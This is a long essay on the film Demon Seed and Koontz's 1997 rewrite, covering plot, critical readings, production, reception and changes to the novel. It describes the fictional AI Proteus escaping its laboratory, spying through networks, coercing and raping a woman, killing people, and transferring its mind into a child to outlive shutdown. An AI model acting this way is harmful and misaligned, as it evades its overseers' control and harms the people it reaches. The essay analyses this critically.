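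Splice Today also objects to Proteus wanting a son, because a Y chromosome would be much harder to make than an X. In the Horror Guys account, Proteus speaks of a son too. The child turns out to be a girl, as any child made from two sets of Susan's chromosomes would be.

The worst biological problem comes later, when the girl proves to be a copy of the dead daughter. Half of that daughter's genes came from Alex and the other half were a random half of Susan's, so an egg with the same half would be almost impossible to find. To copy her, Proteus would need her entire genetic code, and would have to write Alex's half into the sperm and Susan's half into the egg. In 1977 scientists had only just read the full DNA of a small virus, which is about 5,400 letters long, while a human's is about three billion. The 28-day pregnancy and the instant five-year-old are also fantasy, so Splice Today is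 right about the film as a whole, even though the sperm is a better guess than it allows.

### The last scene

When Alex reaches the house, where Proteus is waiting, Susan tells him about the child in the basement. Alex warns Proteus that ICON is about to shut down its brain. In Horror Guys' summary, Proteus doesn't mind as long as the baby survives. It tells the couple to leave the child in the incubator for five days, then destroys itself.

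Critics disagree about who shuts Proteus down. McKenzie and Mawr Gorshin say that the scientists do, but Faber describes a suicide in which Proteus overloads its own circuits, and Horror Guys says that it shuts itself down at the laboratory and in the house. Suicide is more likely, since Horror Guys follows the scene step by step. ICON's order still forces Proteus to act, but Proteus chooses when, after it has seen the child born and given its instructions.

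Alex and Susan look into the incubator before the five days are up and see what appears to be a grotesque little robot. Susan says they have to kill it, but Alex is amazed by it and tries to stop her. They fight until she knocks him out, and she pulls away the tubes connecting the child to the machine. The incubator opens. A figure covered in metal plates, with red discs for eyes, gets up, comes towards them and falls over.

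By now Alex has come round. He removes a plate from the figure's face and finds skin underneath. He takes off the rest and uncovers a human girl who looks just like the daughter who died of leukaemia. She opens her eyes and says "I'm alive" in Proteus's voice. Alex holds her while Susan looks on, apparently unsure what to feel.

The camera then moves into the girl's eye. The Dissolve describes the shot giving way to the cosmic images Susan saw when she conceived. McKenzie notices a blue glint in blackness, which also opens the film and resembles the glint in the house cameras when Proteus takes them over. Both details suggest that Proteus is now looking out through the girl's eyes.

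### Hope or takeover?

Frame Rated calls the last moment "either chilling or hopeful", depending on one's point of view. The hopeful reading rests mainly on what the child might know. Proteus found a treatment for leukaemia and objected to the destruction of the seas, and a person with its knowledge could do a great deal of good. She would also have a body that can hurt and get tired, so she might understand other people's pain in a way Proteus never did. When Susan says she fears a half-human computer that will supersede human beings, Proteus replies that the child is human and "will supersede computers".

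The Dissolve finds this about as reassuring as the film gets, but still not very reassuring. It calls the girl "both perfect and cold" and says her mind may belong to a world that no longer needs humanity as we know it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction goes further and says Proteus is trying to create a super-race, part human and part machine.

The film contains little evidence for a super-race. Proteus makes only one child, and its laboratory and robots are useless without Proteus to run them. The child falls over when she first tries to walk. Any conquest would be slow and would depend on two people who could hand her over to ICON.

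But a smaller takeover has happened. Proteus set out to get a body, and killed a man and raped a woman to do it. Judging by the girl's voice, it seems to have succeeded. This makes the hopeful reading harder to accept, because the audience has to trust Proteus's good intentions towards mankind after seeing how it treated the one person it lived with. Its medical knowledge may be as valuable as ever, but viewers can't tell from that how the girl will act when somebody refuses her something.

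### A human face

McKenzie is most interested in how quickly Susan and Alex give up any thought of killing the child. Susan was frantic to destroy it a minute earlier. Then the plates come off, and it becomes unthinkable, even after the girl speaks in her rapist's voice. McKenzie cites the title of a horror film that Narciso Ibáñez Serrador had released the year before, *Who Can Kill a Child?*

Only the child's appearance has changed. She had the same mind and flesh inside the metal, so if it is wrong to kill her now, it was wrong when she looked like a robot. Susan came close to doing something terrible because of how the child looked. She could answer that she didn't know there was a person inside, which is a good defence for a panicking mother. It doesn't help much with the general problem, because nobody at ICON knew whether there was a person inside Proteus either.

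When the girl says "I'm alive," she contradicts Alex, who denied early in the film that Proteus was alive. People could dismiss that claim from a machine, but Alex accepts it at once from a girl with his daughter's face, or at least he picks her up. Proteus's gamble, as Frame Rated describes it, succeeds within seconds.

This doesn't prove that Proteus deserved to live, or that the child is harmless. Seeing a child's face can make people merciful when they should be careful, and Proteus has already used a picture of a child to control Susan. But the girl's right to live doesn't depend on whether Proteus is innocent. Even if it chose her appearance purely to disarm her parents, she would still be a living girl, and they would need a much better reason to kill her than having been manipulated.

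### God, Satan and Oedipus

Pynadath offers two religious readings, both half in jest. If the film follows *Rosemary's Baby* or *The Omen*, in which an unnatural being forces its offspring on a woman, Proteus is Satan. But Proteus would say it had miraculously made a mortal woman pregnant with a human child who will save the world, which would make it the Christian God.

Mawr Gorshin develops the second idea at length. Christians believe that God the Son is fully God and was born as a man. Proteus likewise fathers a child who is supposed to be itself, so it is both Father and Son. Susan is Mary, and Alex is Joseph, the husband who is not the father. Gorshin likens the knowledge that Proteus offers mankind to the Holy Spirit. Much of the evidence for this reading comes from the 1997 rewrite, in which Proteus talks openly about a messiah, and the film offers less support.

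The parallel fails over consent. In Luke's Gospel an angel tells Mary what will happen and she agrees to it, whereas Proteus gets its child by imprisonment and rape. Gorshin recognises this and concludes that such a Christ would be an Antichrist.

*The Exorcist* (1973), in which a demon possesses a young girl, may be a closer match than either. Frame Rated points out that *Demon Seed*'s opening credits imitate it, and complains that they wrongly lead viewers to expect a story about possession. The last scene partly meets that expectation, when a deep, alien voice comes from a little girl's mouth.

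The Oedipal reading comes from Sigmund Freud's theory that a small boy desires his mother and sees his father as a rival. Faber sees Proteus as Alex's son. At first it sits through lessons and obeys him, then it takes his place by having a child with his wife, Susan. Gorshin adds that Susan is also Proteus's mother, since it intends to be born from her.

The Oedipal reading fits the film's family quite well, since Alex created Proteus after losing a child and Proteus pushes him out of his own house. It fits Proteus's feelings less well. Gorshin admits that the film's Proteus shows no deeper interest in Susan than wanting her to bear the child, and that it declares its love only in the novel. The ending is also a poor fit, because Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother, while the rebellious son here dies and comes back as a little girl in his father's arms. Faber sees this as the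 point, because the story follows a familiar pattern of fathers and sons until the last scene confuses who is male, who is female and who is whose child. Faber reads it as a warning that computers in the home will upset the power structure there.

### Who is the child?

The voice is the best evidence that the child is Proteus. Faber notes that only Proteus's voice stays the same as it moves between bodies, including a screen, a robot arm and the polyhedron. The child speaks in Robert Vaughn's bass, which no five-year-old could produce, so the film presumably uses the voice to tell the audience who is speaking.

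But Proteus calls her "my child", as a parent would. Stephen Bissette, in a book that Collecting Koontz quotes, describes the child both as Proteus itself and as its offspring. He writes that the computer is "literally giving birth to itself", but elsewhere says the baby is presumably called Proteus V, since its father is Proteus IV.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate on Mars with all the traveller's memories. Parfit argued that it matters little whether we call the duplicate the same person, so long as the memories and character carry on. By that standard, Proteus has survived if its mind reached the child intact. Nobody knows whether it did, because Proteus asked for five days in the incubator and Susan pulled out the tubes long before they were up. The girl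 may have everything Proteus knew, or only a voice and a few fragments. Proteus's calm about dying doesn't settle the question, since a parent who expected only to leave a child behind might be just as calm.

The child has the dead daughter's face and perhaps her genes, but none of her memories, so she is at most something like an identical twin born years later. If the copy is exact, all her genes would come from Susan and Alex, which would make Alex her biological father and leave Proteus with no genetic share in her.

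The baby might have had a mind of her own if Proteus had left her alone. Susan gave birth to a human infant, and Proteus then began filling the infant's brain with itself. If that erased someone, the girl in the last scene is Proteus's final victim as well as its child. None of the film's critics seems to consider this, and no moment in the film suggests that the baby might be anyone else.

It is also unclear whether she will keep growing at many times the normal rate, which would make her old before her parents, whether ICON will find out that she exists, and whether Susan will love her, as Proteus intended. In the last shot of the family, Alex is the one holding her.

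## How was the film made, sold and received?

MGM shot Demon Seed in the summer of 1976. At least four people had worked on the script, and the studio's executives were nervous about the director. The film came out in April 1977 with advertisements that promised sex. Most newspaper critics disliked it and it earned little, but the tie-in paperback did much better.

### From the paperback to the shooting script

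Herb Jaffe, who had recently produced *The Wind and the Lion* for MGM, bought the film rights soon after the novel appeared, according to Kimberly Lindbergs's article for TCM. His son Robert wrote the script, and Frame Rated names another son, Steven, as associate producer.

Lindbergs mentions only Robert Jaffe's script of 1975, but more people were involved. Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed (Screenplay)* describes four drafts that have turned up among collectors:

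| Date | Writers | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, about 1975 | Elliott Harold | 112 |
| 15 December 1975 (third draft) | Robert Jaffe | 123 |
| 9 April 1976 | Robert Jaffe and Roger O. Hirson | 119 |
| 17 May 1976 (shooting script) | Jaffe and Hirson, with additions by Elia Katz | 96 |

Only Jaffe and Hirson have a screenplay credit on the film. Hirson, who had written the book of the Broadway musical *Pippin*, seems to have joined once MGM took the project on, since the studio's name first appears on the April draft. Nobody has published a comparison of the drafts, so it is hard to say which of the two men invented Alex, added the dead daughter or wrote Proteus's request to be let out of the box. Frame Rated's critic admires the dialogue between Alex and Proteus, and says the two writers treated the novel as a "serving suggestion".

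The writers cut 23 pages from the script in just over five weeks. A page usually comes to about a minute on screen, so they removed more than twenty minutes of story, which brought the script very close to the film's 94 minutes. The cuts may be one reason Susan has so few scenes to herself between giving in and giving birth. The surviving shooting script is on grey, white and blue paper. Studios use coloured pages to mark revisions, so somebody was probably still rewriting it two weeks before filming began.

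Koontz took no part in any of this. He later signed a copy of the shooting script for a collector and called the film "a good movie in spite of the fact that I didn't write the screenplay".

### How Cammell got the job

Cammell had not directed a feature since *Performance*. Warner Bros. had disliked that film so much that it delayed the release for about two years. The film then made Cammell's name but did not get him work. The Village Voice's *A Dean Koontz–Derived Genre Pound Cake* describes him as having "hippie cred" and being unemployable. Lindbergs says that studio executives were wary of his artistic temperament and his reputation as a drug-using bohemian. He may not have been MGM's first choice, since Lindbergs mentions rumours about many other directors before the studio asked him.

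Lindbergs also thinks Cammell took the job partly because of Nicolas Roeg, his co-director on *Performance*. Roeg had gone on to a successful career, and Cammell was disappointed to have no part in producing Roeg's science-fiction film *The Man Who Fell to Earth* (1976). The journalist David Del Valle, who knew Cammell, denies any ill feeling. But in Del Valle's *Interview with Donald Cammell* (1998), Cammell says of the credit Roeg received for *Performance* that "it does aggravate an already open wound". Lindbergs seems closer to the truth about the resentment, but it doesn't follow that resentment made Cammell choose this film, since he also needed the money.

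Lindbergs says Cammell told MGM he would direct only if Julie Christie agreed to play Susan. Cammell remembered it similarly, calling himself "the reason they got Julie Christie". Christie had won an Oscar for *Darling* (1965) and had recently starred in Roeg's *Don't Look Now*. She admired Cammell's earlier work and wanted more physical parts. The film-makers welcomed the script changes she suggested.

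Cammell had been shaping the part of Alex for Marlon Brando, who greatly admired *Performance*, but MGM did not want two difficult men on one film and cast Fritz Weaver. Brando might not have taken the role anyway. Chang reports that at about this time Brando found out that Cammell, then in his forties, was involved with the teenage daughter of one of Brando's long-term lovers, and that Brando wanted Cammell deported.

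Filming began on 1 June 1976, and the *Atlanta Journal* reported on 19 August that it had finished. Bill Butler, who had shot *Jaws*, was the cinematographer, and Cammell brought in Frank Mazzola, an editor from *Performance*. Koontz did not attend all of the filming, and he joked to the same collector that he was sorry they had closed the set to outsiders on the day of Christie's nude scene.

### Did Cammell want to make a comedy?

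People who write about the film often say that Cammell planned it as a comedy and that MGM refused. The evidence is two remarks, both first published after Cammell's suicide in April 1996.

The first is a single sentence in Chang's article of that summer, where Drew Hammond says that "Cammell planned the film as a comedy." Chang adds that the studio demanded a serious film. Hammond worked with Cammell on his last screenplay, which was still unproduced when Cammell died. There is no sign that Hammond was involved in Demon Seed twenty years earlier, so he was presumably repeating something Cammell had told him.

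The second comes from Del Valle, who wrote that Cammell found the idea of a woman and a machine reproducing "hysterically funny" and that MGM "wasn't laughing". Del Valle is a better witness because he had interviewed Cammell about his films in June 1988. But he made the claim in the introduction he wrote ten years later, in his own words rather than Cammell's. He also dates the production to 1978, the year after the film came out.

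In the 1988 interview, quoted in SlashFilm's *This Dean Koontz Sci-Fi Film Might've Been A Cult Classic If Not*, Cammell calls Demon Seed "a very unhappy experience" and says the front office "loved everything until they got their hands on my rough cut". He says the film got "bloody respectable notices", but "it wasn't my vision". He doesn't mention comedy there. If the executives loved everything until they saw the rough cut, they can't have been forbidding jokes over the summer, though they could have cut some afterwards. Koontz remembers them as enthusiastic throughout the editing, but he was an outsider and Cammell was there.

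Critics have disagreed about whether the film is funny. Kevin Thomas of the *Los Angeles Times* rather liked it in 1977 but complained of its "relentless earnestness" and wanted some wit. Ryan Gilbey found plenty of wit when he reviewed the British video release in The Independent's *The white heat of technophobia* (1996). He thought that Susan and Proteus squabble "like an old married couple", and enjoyed the idea of a husband coming home to find his wife carrying his computer's child. His review appeared a few weeks before Chang's article, so he probably saw the humour without prompting. A later critic credits the film with "macabre apocalyptic comedy" in LA Weekly's *Here Comes the Sun*.

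Cammell probably found the premise funny, and he and MGM fairly clearly fell out over the cut. The claim that MGM turned down a comedy combines these two points, but there is no good evidence for it. Reading the May 1976 shooting script could test the claim, since the script should contain any jokes the studio later removed.

### Who made the polyhedron and the light show?

The polyhedron that does Proteus's heavy work in the second half of the film was a physical prop. Frame Rated credits it to Glen Robinson, who ran the mechanical effects. Robinson had started in the prop department on *The Wizard of Oz* and worked on *Forbidden Planet*, and in 1976 he built the mechanical ape for *King Kong*. He shared special Academy Awards for that film and for *Logan's Run*. None of the film's critics explains how he made the polyhedron move, and Frame Rated's reviewer gives up on the question. Gilbey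 compares it to a Rubik's Snake, a toy made of plastic wedges that twist against one another. The comparison describes the shape well, though it makes the polyhedron seem less menacing.

Frank Griffin, who had worked on the make-up for *Westworld*, made Walter's severed head and the child's metal shell. The cast list names two performers as the child, Tiffany Potter and Felix Silla. Silla was a very small adult actor who had played Cousin Itt in *The Addams Family*, so he presumably wore the shell.

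It is much harder to attribute the abstract images, which appear on the screen where Proteus talks to the staff and again when it shows Susan its visions. Different critics credit three different people.

Jordan Belson is the most famous of them and may have done the least. He was a San Francisco artist who made short abstract films of drifting light. He worked without a computer, using lights and moving parts on what he called an optical bench and filming the results. According to Eisenberg (1983), in *Low Tech Effects*, an article for the effects magazine *Cinefex*, Belson only let the production buy footage from his earlier films for the computer screens. Eisenberg adds that *The Right Stuff*, in 1983, was the first commercial feature whose makers asked Belson to create images specially for many of its sequences. Lindbergs, however, credits him with "stunning computer animation" on *Demon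 Seed*, and The Village Voice's critic also calls him the animator. Eisenberg's account is more reliable because Eisenberg had talked to people who worked with Belson and was writing only six years after the film.

Ron Hays supervised the electronic effects, according to Frame Rated, and a programme note from BAMPFA, the Berkeley art museum and film archive, credits him and Belson jointly for the images. Hays came from public television in Boston. GBH's *Music Image Workshop* describes a project of 1972 to 1974 in which he used the Paik-Abe video synthesizer to make pictures to accompany music. The synthesizer bent, coloured and layered television signals electronically, much as a music synthesizer shapes sound. Hays was an obvious choice to depict a computer's thoughts because the pictures could change while somebody was speaking.

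Bo Gehring supplied the film's computer-generated imagery, but it is unclear how much of the film that was. Ohio State University's *Bo Gehring and Associates*, a chapter in a history of computer graphics, says only that he produced animation for it. History of CG's *Bo Gehring Associates* says he made vector graphics, pictures drawn in glowing lines like a wire model, for the computer displays on the set. Frame Rated's reviewer, however, claims that Gehring developed the whole sequence of visions with the University of Utah, using a process called Synthavision.

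Synthavision is at least plausible. It belonged to MAGI, which Gehring had joined in 1972 to set up its image-making division, and it later produced some of the images in *Tron*. But it was designed to draw shaded solid objects, and the visions are mostly clouds, glows and drifting colours, which Belson and Hays already knew how to make. The date also raises doubts, because Gehring founded his own company in 1977, after filming had ended. He either made the displays before founding it or added them to the film later.

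So Hays most probably assembled the sequence from his own video images, Belson's old footage and some of Gehring's computer graphics. If so, most of what the audience takes for the inside of a computer's mind was made with lamps, lenses and television equipment. Clyde Gilmour of the *Toronto Star* thought the light show might win an Oscar, but it was not nominated. The only nominees for visual effects that year were *Star Wars*, which won, and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*.

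### The voice and the music

Robert Vaughn, famous as the suave secret agent in the television series *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, voiced Proteus IV uncredited. None of the film's historians seems to know why. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, because Lawrence DeVine of the *Philadelphia Inquirer* recognised the voice within a day or so of the opening. The missing credit has confused people since. Paul Sherman's DVD review for TCM praises the computer's "menacing, HAL-like calm" but credits the voice to Berry Kroeger, who plays one of the men at the institute.

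Vaughn makes Proteus sound cultivated and slightly bored. Gilbey hears a "bizarre approximation" of HAL crossed with a man about town. Frame Rated's critic notices traces of feeling enter the voice as the film goes on, and can't tell whether Proteus has the feelings or is faking them to influence people. That uncertainty helps the story, and a flatter mechanical voice would have removed it.

Jerry Fielding, who had written the music for *The Wild Bunch* and *Straw Dogs*, composed the score. He first tried several electronic pieces in the style of musique concrète, which is made by recording ordinary sounds and altering them. Ian Underwood, once a member of Frank Zappa's band, performed them. The film used none of these pieces, though Fielding apparently rewrote some of the material for orchestra. The orchestral version still has some odd noises, and Frame Rated's reviewer picks out scratchy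 combs and distant horns. Film Score Monthly released both versions in 2003 on a CD shared with *Soylent Green*, which was limited to 3,000 copies, according to Collecting Koontz's *Film & Video*.

### How MGM sold it

Koontz liked the film and blames its failure on the advertising. He says the studio started with a classy poster and stylish newspaper advertisements, but executives decided at a late stage that science-fiction films never made money. By his account, they cut the advertising budget and switched to a sleazy campaign that sold the film on the prospect of seeing Julie Christie naked. He thinks this drove away science-fiction readers, thoughtful people and anyone capable of embarrassment, and that fewer people wanted what he calls a "wow-wow sensation" than the studio hoped.

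The surviving publicity supports Koontz's account of the tone, although he was writing 33 years later, for laughs, and had an interest in blaming somebody else. Lindbergs describes a poster with a partly clothed Christie on her back and quotes the line "Never was a woman violated as profanely." In the trailer, a booming voice repeatedly tells the audience that Christie "carries the demon seed: fear for her!" A San Francisco reviewer who admired the film complained at the time that it was "foolishly being sold as a horror film". The campaign used the rape of the main character as a selling point, which has embarrassed most of the film's later defenders.

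Koontz's claim that the promise of nudity was a lie is less well supported. Perry Stewart, reviewing the film for the *Fort Worth Star-Telegram*, also said there was no nudity. But Sherman mentions a naked Susan reflected in the shower, and Koontz's own joke about the closed set implies that there was a nude scene.

It is also uncertain whether the advertisements hurt the film, and nobody has figures that would settle the question. Lindbergs says they brought it a lot of attention. Frame Rated's critic thinks the trouble was that the campaign mixed Satanic horror, sex and serious science fiction instead of focusing on one, so two-thirds of any audience had come for something else.

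Reviews in Philadelphia, Fort Worth, Chicago and Toronto between 2 and 6 April suggest that the film reached many places a week before New York. An invitation survives to a "Special Showing" at MGM's own theatre on 4 April. Lindbergs and Frame Rated's reviewer both say that *Star Wars* overshadowed *Demon Seed*. *Star Wars* did change what people expected from science fiction, but it opened on 25 May, too late to explain a weak April, and *Demon Seed* had probably done most of its business by then.

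### What the film and the book earned

The usual box-office figure for Demon Seed, $2 million, goes back to the film historian Richard Nowell. It most likely refers to rentals, the money that cinemas passed on to the distributor after keeping their own share. The American trade press of the 1970s ranked films by rentals and did not normally report total ticket sales. Cinemas kept very roughly half, so people in the United States and Canada may have spent about $4 million on tickets. The average ticket cost a little over two dollars in 1977, so the audience would have been somewhat under two million.

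MGM had to pay for prints and advertising out of the $2 million before it could start to recover what it had spent on the film. Koontz calls the budget modest and the business "mediocre", but the business was worse than that. By comparison, *Star Wars* brought in more than $100 million in rentals before the end of the year.

The book did very well by comparison. Koontz says the film led to sales of nearly two million paperbacks worldwide in one year. If the estimate of the audience is about right, the novel may have had almost as many buyers around the world as the film had viewers in North American cinemas. Koontz offers two explanations, that people were curious about artificial intelligence or that they expected Christie to be naked in the film. The Japanese publisher seems to have favoured the second, since its edition carried six photographs of naked women, none of which showed Christie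 or a computer. The sales did not make Koontz well known, and he admits that few of those readers came back for his next book.

### The reviews of 1977

People usually quote the film's hostile reviews. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* called it "gadget-happy American moviemaking at its most ponderously silly" and thought Christie too sensible an actress to look frightened. Gene Siskel gave it one and a half stars out of four in the *Chicago Tribune* and said Christie had no business in such junk. Rex Reed called it "pure trash" in the New York *Daily News*, under the headline "Try Not to Throw Up", and blamed it for driving audiences away just when cinemas needed them.

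These critics disliked the film for different reasons. Canby thought it was stupid, as did George McKinnon of the *Boston Globe*, who found it "devilishly dumb". Reed thought it was disgusting. Patrick Gibbs of London's *Daily Telegraph* found it "so silly and so nasty" that he stopped describing the plot. In Philadelphia, DeVine suspected that all the expensive-looking science fiction was there to justify a scene of Christie tied down at the mercy of a machine, and wrote that "She, and we, deserve better." Gary Arnold of the *Washington Post* also objected to the sexual politics. Scott Macrae of the *Vancouver Sun*, by contrast, used a film about rape to make jokes about computers needing "a little nookie".

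*Variety* published the first review, on 30 March, and the most favourable. It praised the performances, Cammell's direction and a "most credible and literate screenplay". Kevin Thomas called the film "fairly scary" and admired the effort to make Susan's situation believable. Gilmour, in Toronto, called it a "smashing science-fiction spectacle" but thought it neglected its human relationships. John Pym, in Britain's *Monthly Film Bulletin*, similarly found the relationship between Susan and Proteus undeveloped. He thought the film would have been better if the computer had been more sympathetic than the people who built it.

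According to SlashFilm, critics mostly reviled the film as unwatchable garbage, but Cammell remembered respectable notices and Koontz says that many critics were kind. Among the reviews that people still quote, hostile ones outnumber favourable ones by about two to one. Both men may have remembered the reception as warmer than it was because the favourable reviews included those in *Variety* and the *Los Angeles Times*, which people in the film industry read.

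### Later opinion

Critics have become more respectful, but they still disagree about the film. In August 2023 Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews, listed 28 reviews of Demon Seed, 16 of them (57%) favourable and 12 unfavourable, with an average score of 5.8 out of 10. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores and gives some publications more weight than others, rates the film 55 out of 100, based on nine reviews. With so few reviews, neither number shows much beyond a divided opinion.

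Defenders of the film usually argue that it was out of step with its year. Gilbey pointed out in 1996 that *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters* both embraced technology, while *Demon Seed* reflected a fear that it would make people helpless, and thought the film might have been ahead of its time. Sherman considers it one of the last flourishes of an adventurous decade in Hollywood, before the studios began to chase blockbusters that twelve-year-olds would see repeatedly. The Village Voice's critic calls it a key example of the period's "queasily resonant pulp", but doubts that Cammell had full control of such explosive material.

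Other critics still dislike the film. Emanuel Levy gives it a C-minus and finds the central idea "trashy and pretentious". Chang, an admirer of Cammell, described it as a farce that Christie "barely holds" together. Nearly all critics praise Christie, including those who dislike everything else about the film. The main exception among later critics is the reviewer at She Blogged By Night, who thought her too strong for the part, which is close to Canby's objection.

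### Revivals, imitations and a remake that hasn't happened

MGM/UA released Demon Seed on videotape in 1984 and on laserdisc in 1985. Warner followed with a DVD in 2005 and a Blu-ray in 2017, and the BFI streams the film, describing it as a "home-invasion" thriller. It went to the festival of fantastic film at Avoriaz, France, in 1978, and FilmAffinity lists it as a nominee for the Grand Prix. Since then, it has mostly been shown in cinemas as part of Cammell's body of work. BAMPFA has screened it in Berkeley, and the Los Angeles County Museum of Art included it in a weekend of his four features.

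Cammell's death and the slow growth of *Performance*'s reputation probably drew more attention to *Demon Seed* than anything in the film did. Rebecca and Sam Umland published a biography of Cammell in 2006. In 2016, the film podcast The Projection Booth interviewed them and Gerrit Graham, who played Walter, about *Demon Seed*. According to Collecting Koontz, a 75-minute documentary on Cammell spends about five minutes on the film.

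The film's suspected influence on other films is hard to prove. The film scholar Christine Cornea, quoted by Collecting Koontz, calls it formative for many later science-fiction films with a woman at the centre. She sees its influence in *Hardware* (1990), in which a military robot rebuilds itself in a woman's flat and attacks her. The roboticist who runs Robotics Through Science Fiction traces stories about murderous smart houses back to Koontz's novel, and dismisses the film as "pretty bad". Frame Rated's reviewer thinks the idea has become a cliché and cites two episodes of *Scooby-Doo*. The best-known descendant is probably a segment of *The Simpsons*' 2001 Halloween episode, in which a house computer with Pierce Brosnan's voice falls for Marge and tries to get rid of Homer. The segment leaves out the pregnancy, and has very likely had a bigger audience than *Demon Seed*.

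Koontz wrote in 2010 that about once a year a film producer approached him about the story, excited by how timely the idea had become and by what modern effects could do with it. He could only refer them to MGM, or whoever now owned its assets, for the film rights. None of them managed to get the rights. Koontz said the studio would rather earn nothing from them than sell them, but he didn't know why.

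The ownership is confusing. Ted Turner bought MGM's older films in 1986 and they later passed to Warner, which is why Warner sells the discs. But remake rights aren't always sold with the film. MGM was one of the companies behind the 2015 remake of *Poltergeist*, although Warner owned the original by then, so Koontz may well have been right to send producers to MGM. A studio might also have other reasons not to remake the film. The Village Voice's critic, after describing the blackmail and rape in the plot, invites readers to "try and imagine a remake". Filmmakers would have to decide whose side of the story to tell, and they could hardly show the rape as a light show again.

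### Do AI researchers mention it?

Few AI researchers or safety writers seem to have written about *Demon Seed*, and those who have mostly did so for fun or for teaching. David Pynadath, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, treats Proteus as a badly behaved colleague in his column. *Robotics Through Science Fiction* uses stories to explain how robots work. *Demon Seed (1977) & Restrictions on Machine Learning in AI*, a post on an Emory ScholarBlogs site about AI in film, connects the film with limits on what machines should be allowed to learn. It opens by warning that the film is uncomfortable to watch, and compares it to art-house horror such as *Eraserhead*.

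That discomfort may be a large part of why people use HAL as an example more often than Proteus. A lecturer who wants a machine that disobeys can show HAL refusing to open a door, and the audience will know the scene. A lecturer who uses Proteus has to bring up a rape, and then either discuss it properly or pass over it. *Demon Seed* was also a flop, unlike *2001* and *The Terminator*, and writers who want a quick comparison choose a film they don't have to explain.

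General readers have been quicker to see the connection. Bubbles' *I'm sure someone at the studio at some point described this project*, a blog post prompted by a video about the film's editing, remarks on how closely the film resembles current stories about AI. The blogger thinks that if a remake had a different title, few viewers would guess that the novel behind it was more than fifty years old. The post also points out that the film's main ingredients were familiar well before 1977, since a supercomputer had already taken over the world in *Colossus*.

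## What did Koontz change in the 1997 rewrite, and why?

Koontz kept the premise and replaced nearly everything else. In the 1997 rewrite, Proteus narrates the whole story after Susan has beaten it, and tries to persuade its makers to let it out again. Susan designs virtual-reality games and resists from the start. Proteus has no tentacles or robots, so it uses a man called Shenk to hit her, tie her to a bed and make her pregnant. Koontz also meant the new version to be funny, and most of the humour comes from Proteus not realising how it sounds.

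### Why Koontz rewrote it

Koontz reread the 1973 novel when Berkley was preparing to reissue it, and found it "more a clever idea than it was a novel". Its technology had dated too, and its 1995 setting was two years in the past by 1997. In the rewrite he added humour, which had become a regular part of his suspense novels since the first version.

By 1997 Koontz was used to rewriting old books. According to Publishers Weekly's *Making the Past Perfect* (1998), he set out in 1994 to "spruce up" *Invasion*, a science-fiction thriller he had published in 1973 as Aaron Wolfe, but he replaced every line and published the result as *Winter Moon*. From 1995 he revised every pen-name novel he reissued under his own name, and he also revised *Demon Seed*, which had always carried his name. No contract required the revisions, and nobody paid him extra for them. He admitted that one motive was ego,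 but said the originals were "not quite adequate" for readers paying eight dollars for a paperback.

That explains why he wrote a new book, but not why the old one couldn't stay in print. The critic at The Bedlam Files says Koontz bought the rights to his early novels so that nobody could reprint them. Koontz told Publishers Weekly that he doubted the world of literature was in mourning for the original *Invasion*. He is probably right about most readers, but some prefer the first *Demon Seed*.

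### What happens in the new version

Proteus begins the book in darkness, because its makers have cut it off from the cameras, microphones and databanks it once had access to. It is pleading with Alex Harris, the head of the project that built it. Other people are evidently listening too, since Proteus refers to transcripts and proceedings and complains that the court is hostile. The reader knows from the opening pages that Proteus has lost, but not yet how.

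Before it reached Susan, Proteus learned to leave the laboratory through the World Wide Web. Steve Calvert describes it getting into secret government databases and spying on rich and famous people through their security systems. It wanted a film star to bear its child, ideally Winona Ryder, but it chose Susan, Alex's former wife, because a computer controls everything in her house and Alex had left a machine in the basement that Proteus could use. According to TV Tropes, Proteus admits it was very lucky to find such a house with a suitable woman in it. Its later declarations of love are hard to take seriously, since it picked her largely because it could get at her.

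Susan is 34 and alone at night because her few staff go home. Just after midnight, an alarm sounds briefly and stops by itself, which has never happened before. She checks every camera and finds nobody, and the house computer tells her all is well. Proteus is watching her through the bedroom camera. It also reads the diary she keeps on the house computer, and calls this an indiscretion rather than a crime.

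In Mawr Gorshin's chapter-by-chapter account, Proteus tries to win Susan over by speaking in the voices of famous actors, including Tom Hanks and Sean Connery. She is not charmed, and when it adapts Shakespeare to ask whether it does not bleed, she calls it "a talking waffle iron". A reader copied out this exchange on Goodreads' review page for *Security*, the book's German title.

In the basement she finds Shenk and the incubator Proteus has prepared for the child. She kicks Shenk in the groin when he tries to seize her. Proteus makes him slap her until she loses consciousness, and she lies on the floor for more than twenty minutes before Shenk ties her to a bed. Then Fritz Arling, her major-domo, arrives, and Shenk kills him with a meat cleaver.

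Proteus makes Susan pregnant by force, again using Shenk. After four weeks she looks six months pregnant. The child, whose genes come partly from other species, finishes growing in the incubator. Proteus plans to move its own mind into the child's body, become Susan's lover and father a second child, an exact copy of the first with the same mind. Every later child would also have Proteus's mind.

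One reader on Goodreads calls this plan idiotic, since it depends on founding a race by incest with one woman. Koontz surely intended it to be. Proteus wants the later children conceived more conventionally, and if those pregnancies also last a normal length of time, its master race will have about ten members before Susan is too old to have more.

### Susan's rehearsals

Susan's father, Alfred, sexually abused her from the age of five until she was seventeen. As an adult she has built a virtual-reality programme of scripted scenarios in which she becomes a child again, faces him and can defend herself as she could not at the time. The idea was topical, because psychologists had begun treating phobias with virtual reality by the mid-1990s. She has never dared to run one scenario, which is based on his threats to kill her if she resisted. According to TV Tropes, running it gives her the courage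 to attack Proteus.

This is one of the rewrite's better inventions because it makes her victory believable. She is still a recluse, as in the 1973 novel, but she has had years of practice against an opponent who knew her well and expected her to obey.

It also makes Proteus look worse. Proteus has read about the abuse in her diary and says her childhood moved it, but then it imprisons her and takes control of her body as her father did. She gave her father's name to the house computer, and Mawr Gorshin suggests that she must enjoy giving orders to an Alfred who has to obey. If so, Proteus takes that pleasure from her on the first night, when Alfred stops obeying her.

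### Who is Shenk?

Shenk appears to be a living man, although The Bedlam Files calls him a reanimated corpse. Mawr Gorshin describes a convict whom Proteus breaks out of prison and controls, and TV Tropes adds that he has experimental brain implants meant to modify his behaviour. The passages that readers quote from the novel also fit a living man, since Proteus remarks that Shenk has had a lot of fun with knives over the years. Shenk gets hungry and tired, and he dies when Susan cuts his throat. The confusion may come from his appearance, because Proteus hardly ever lets him eat, sleep or wash.

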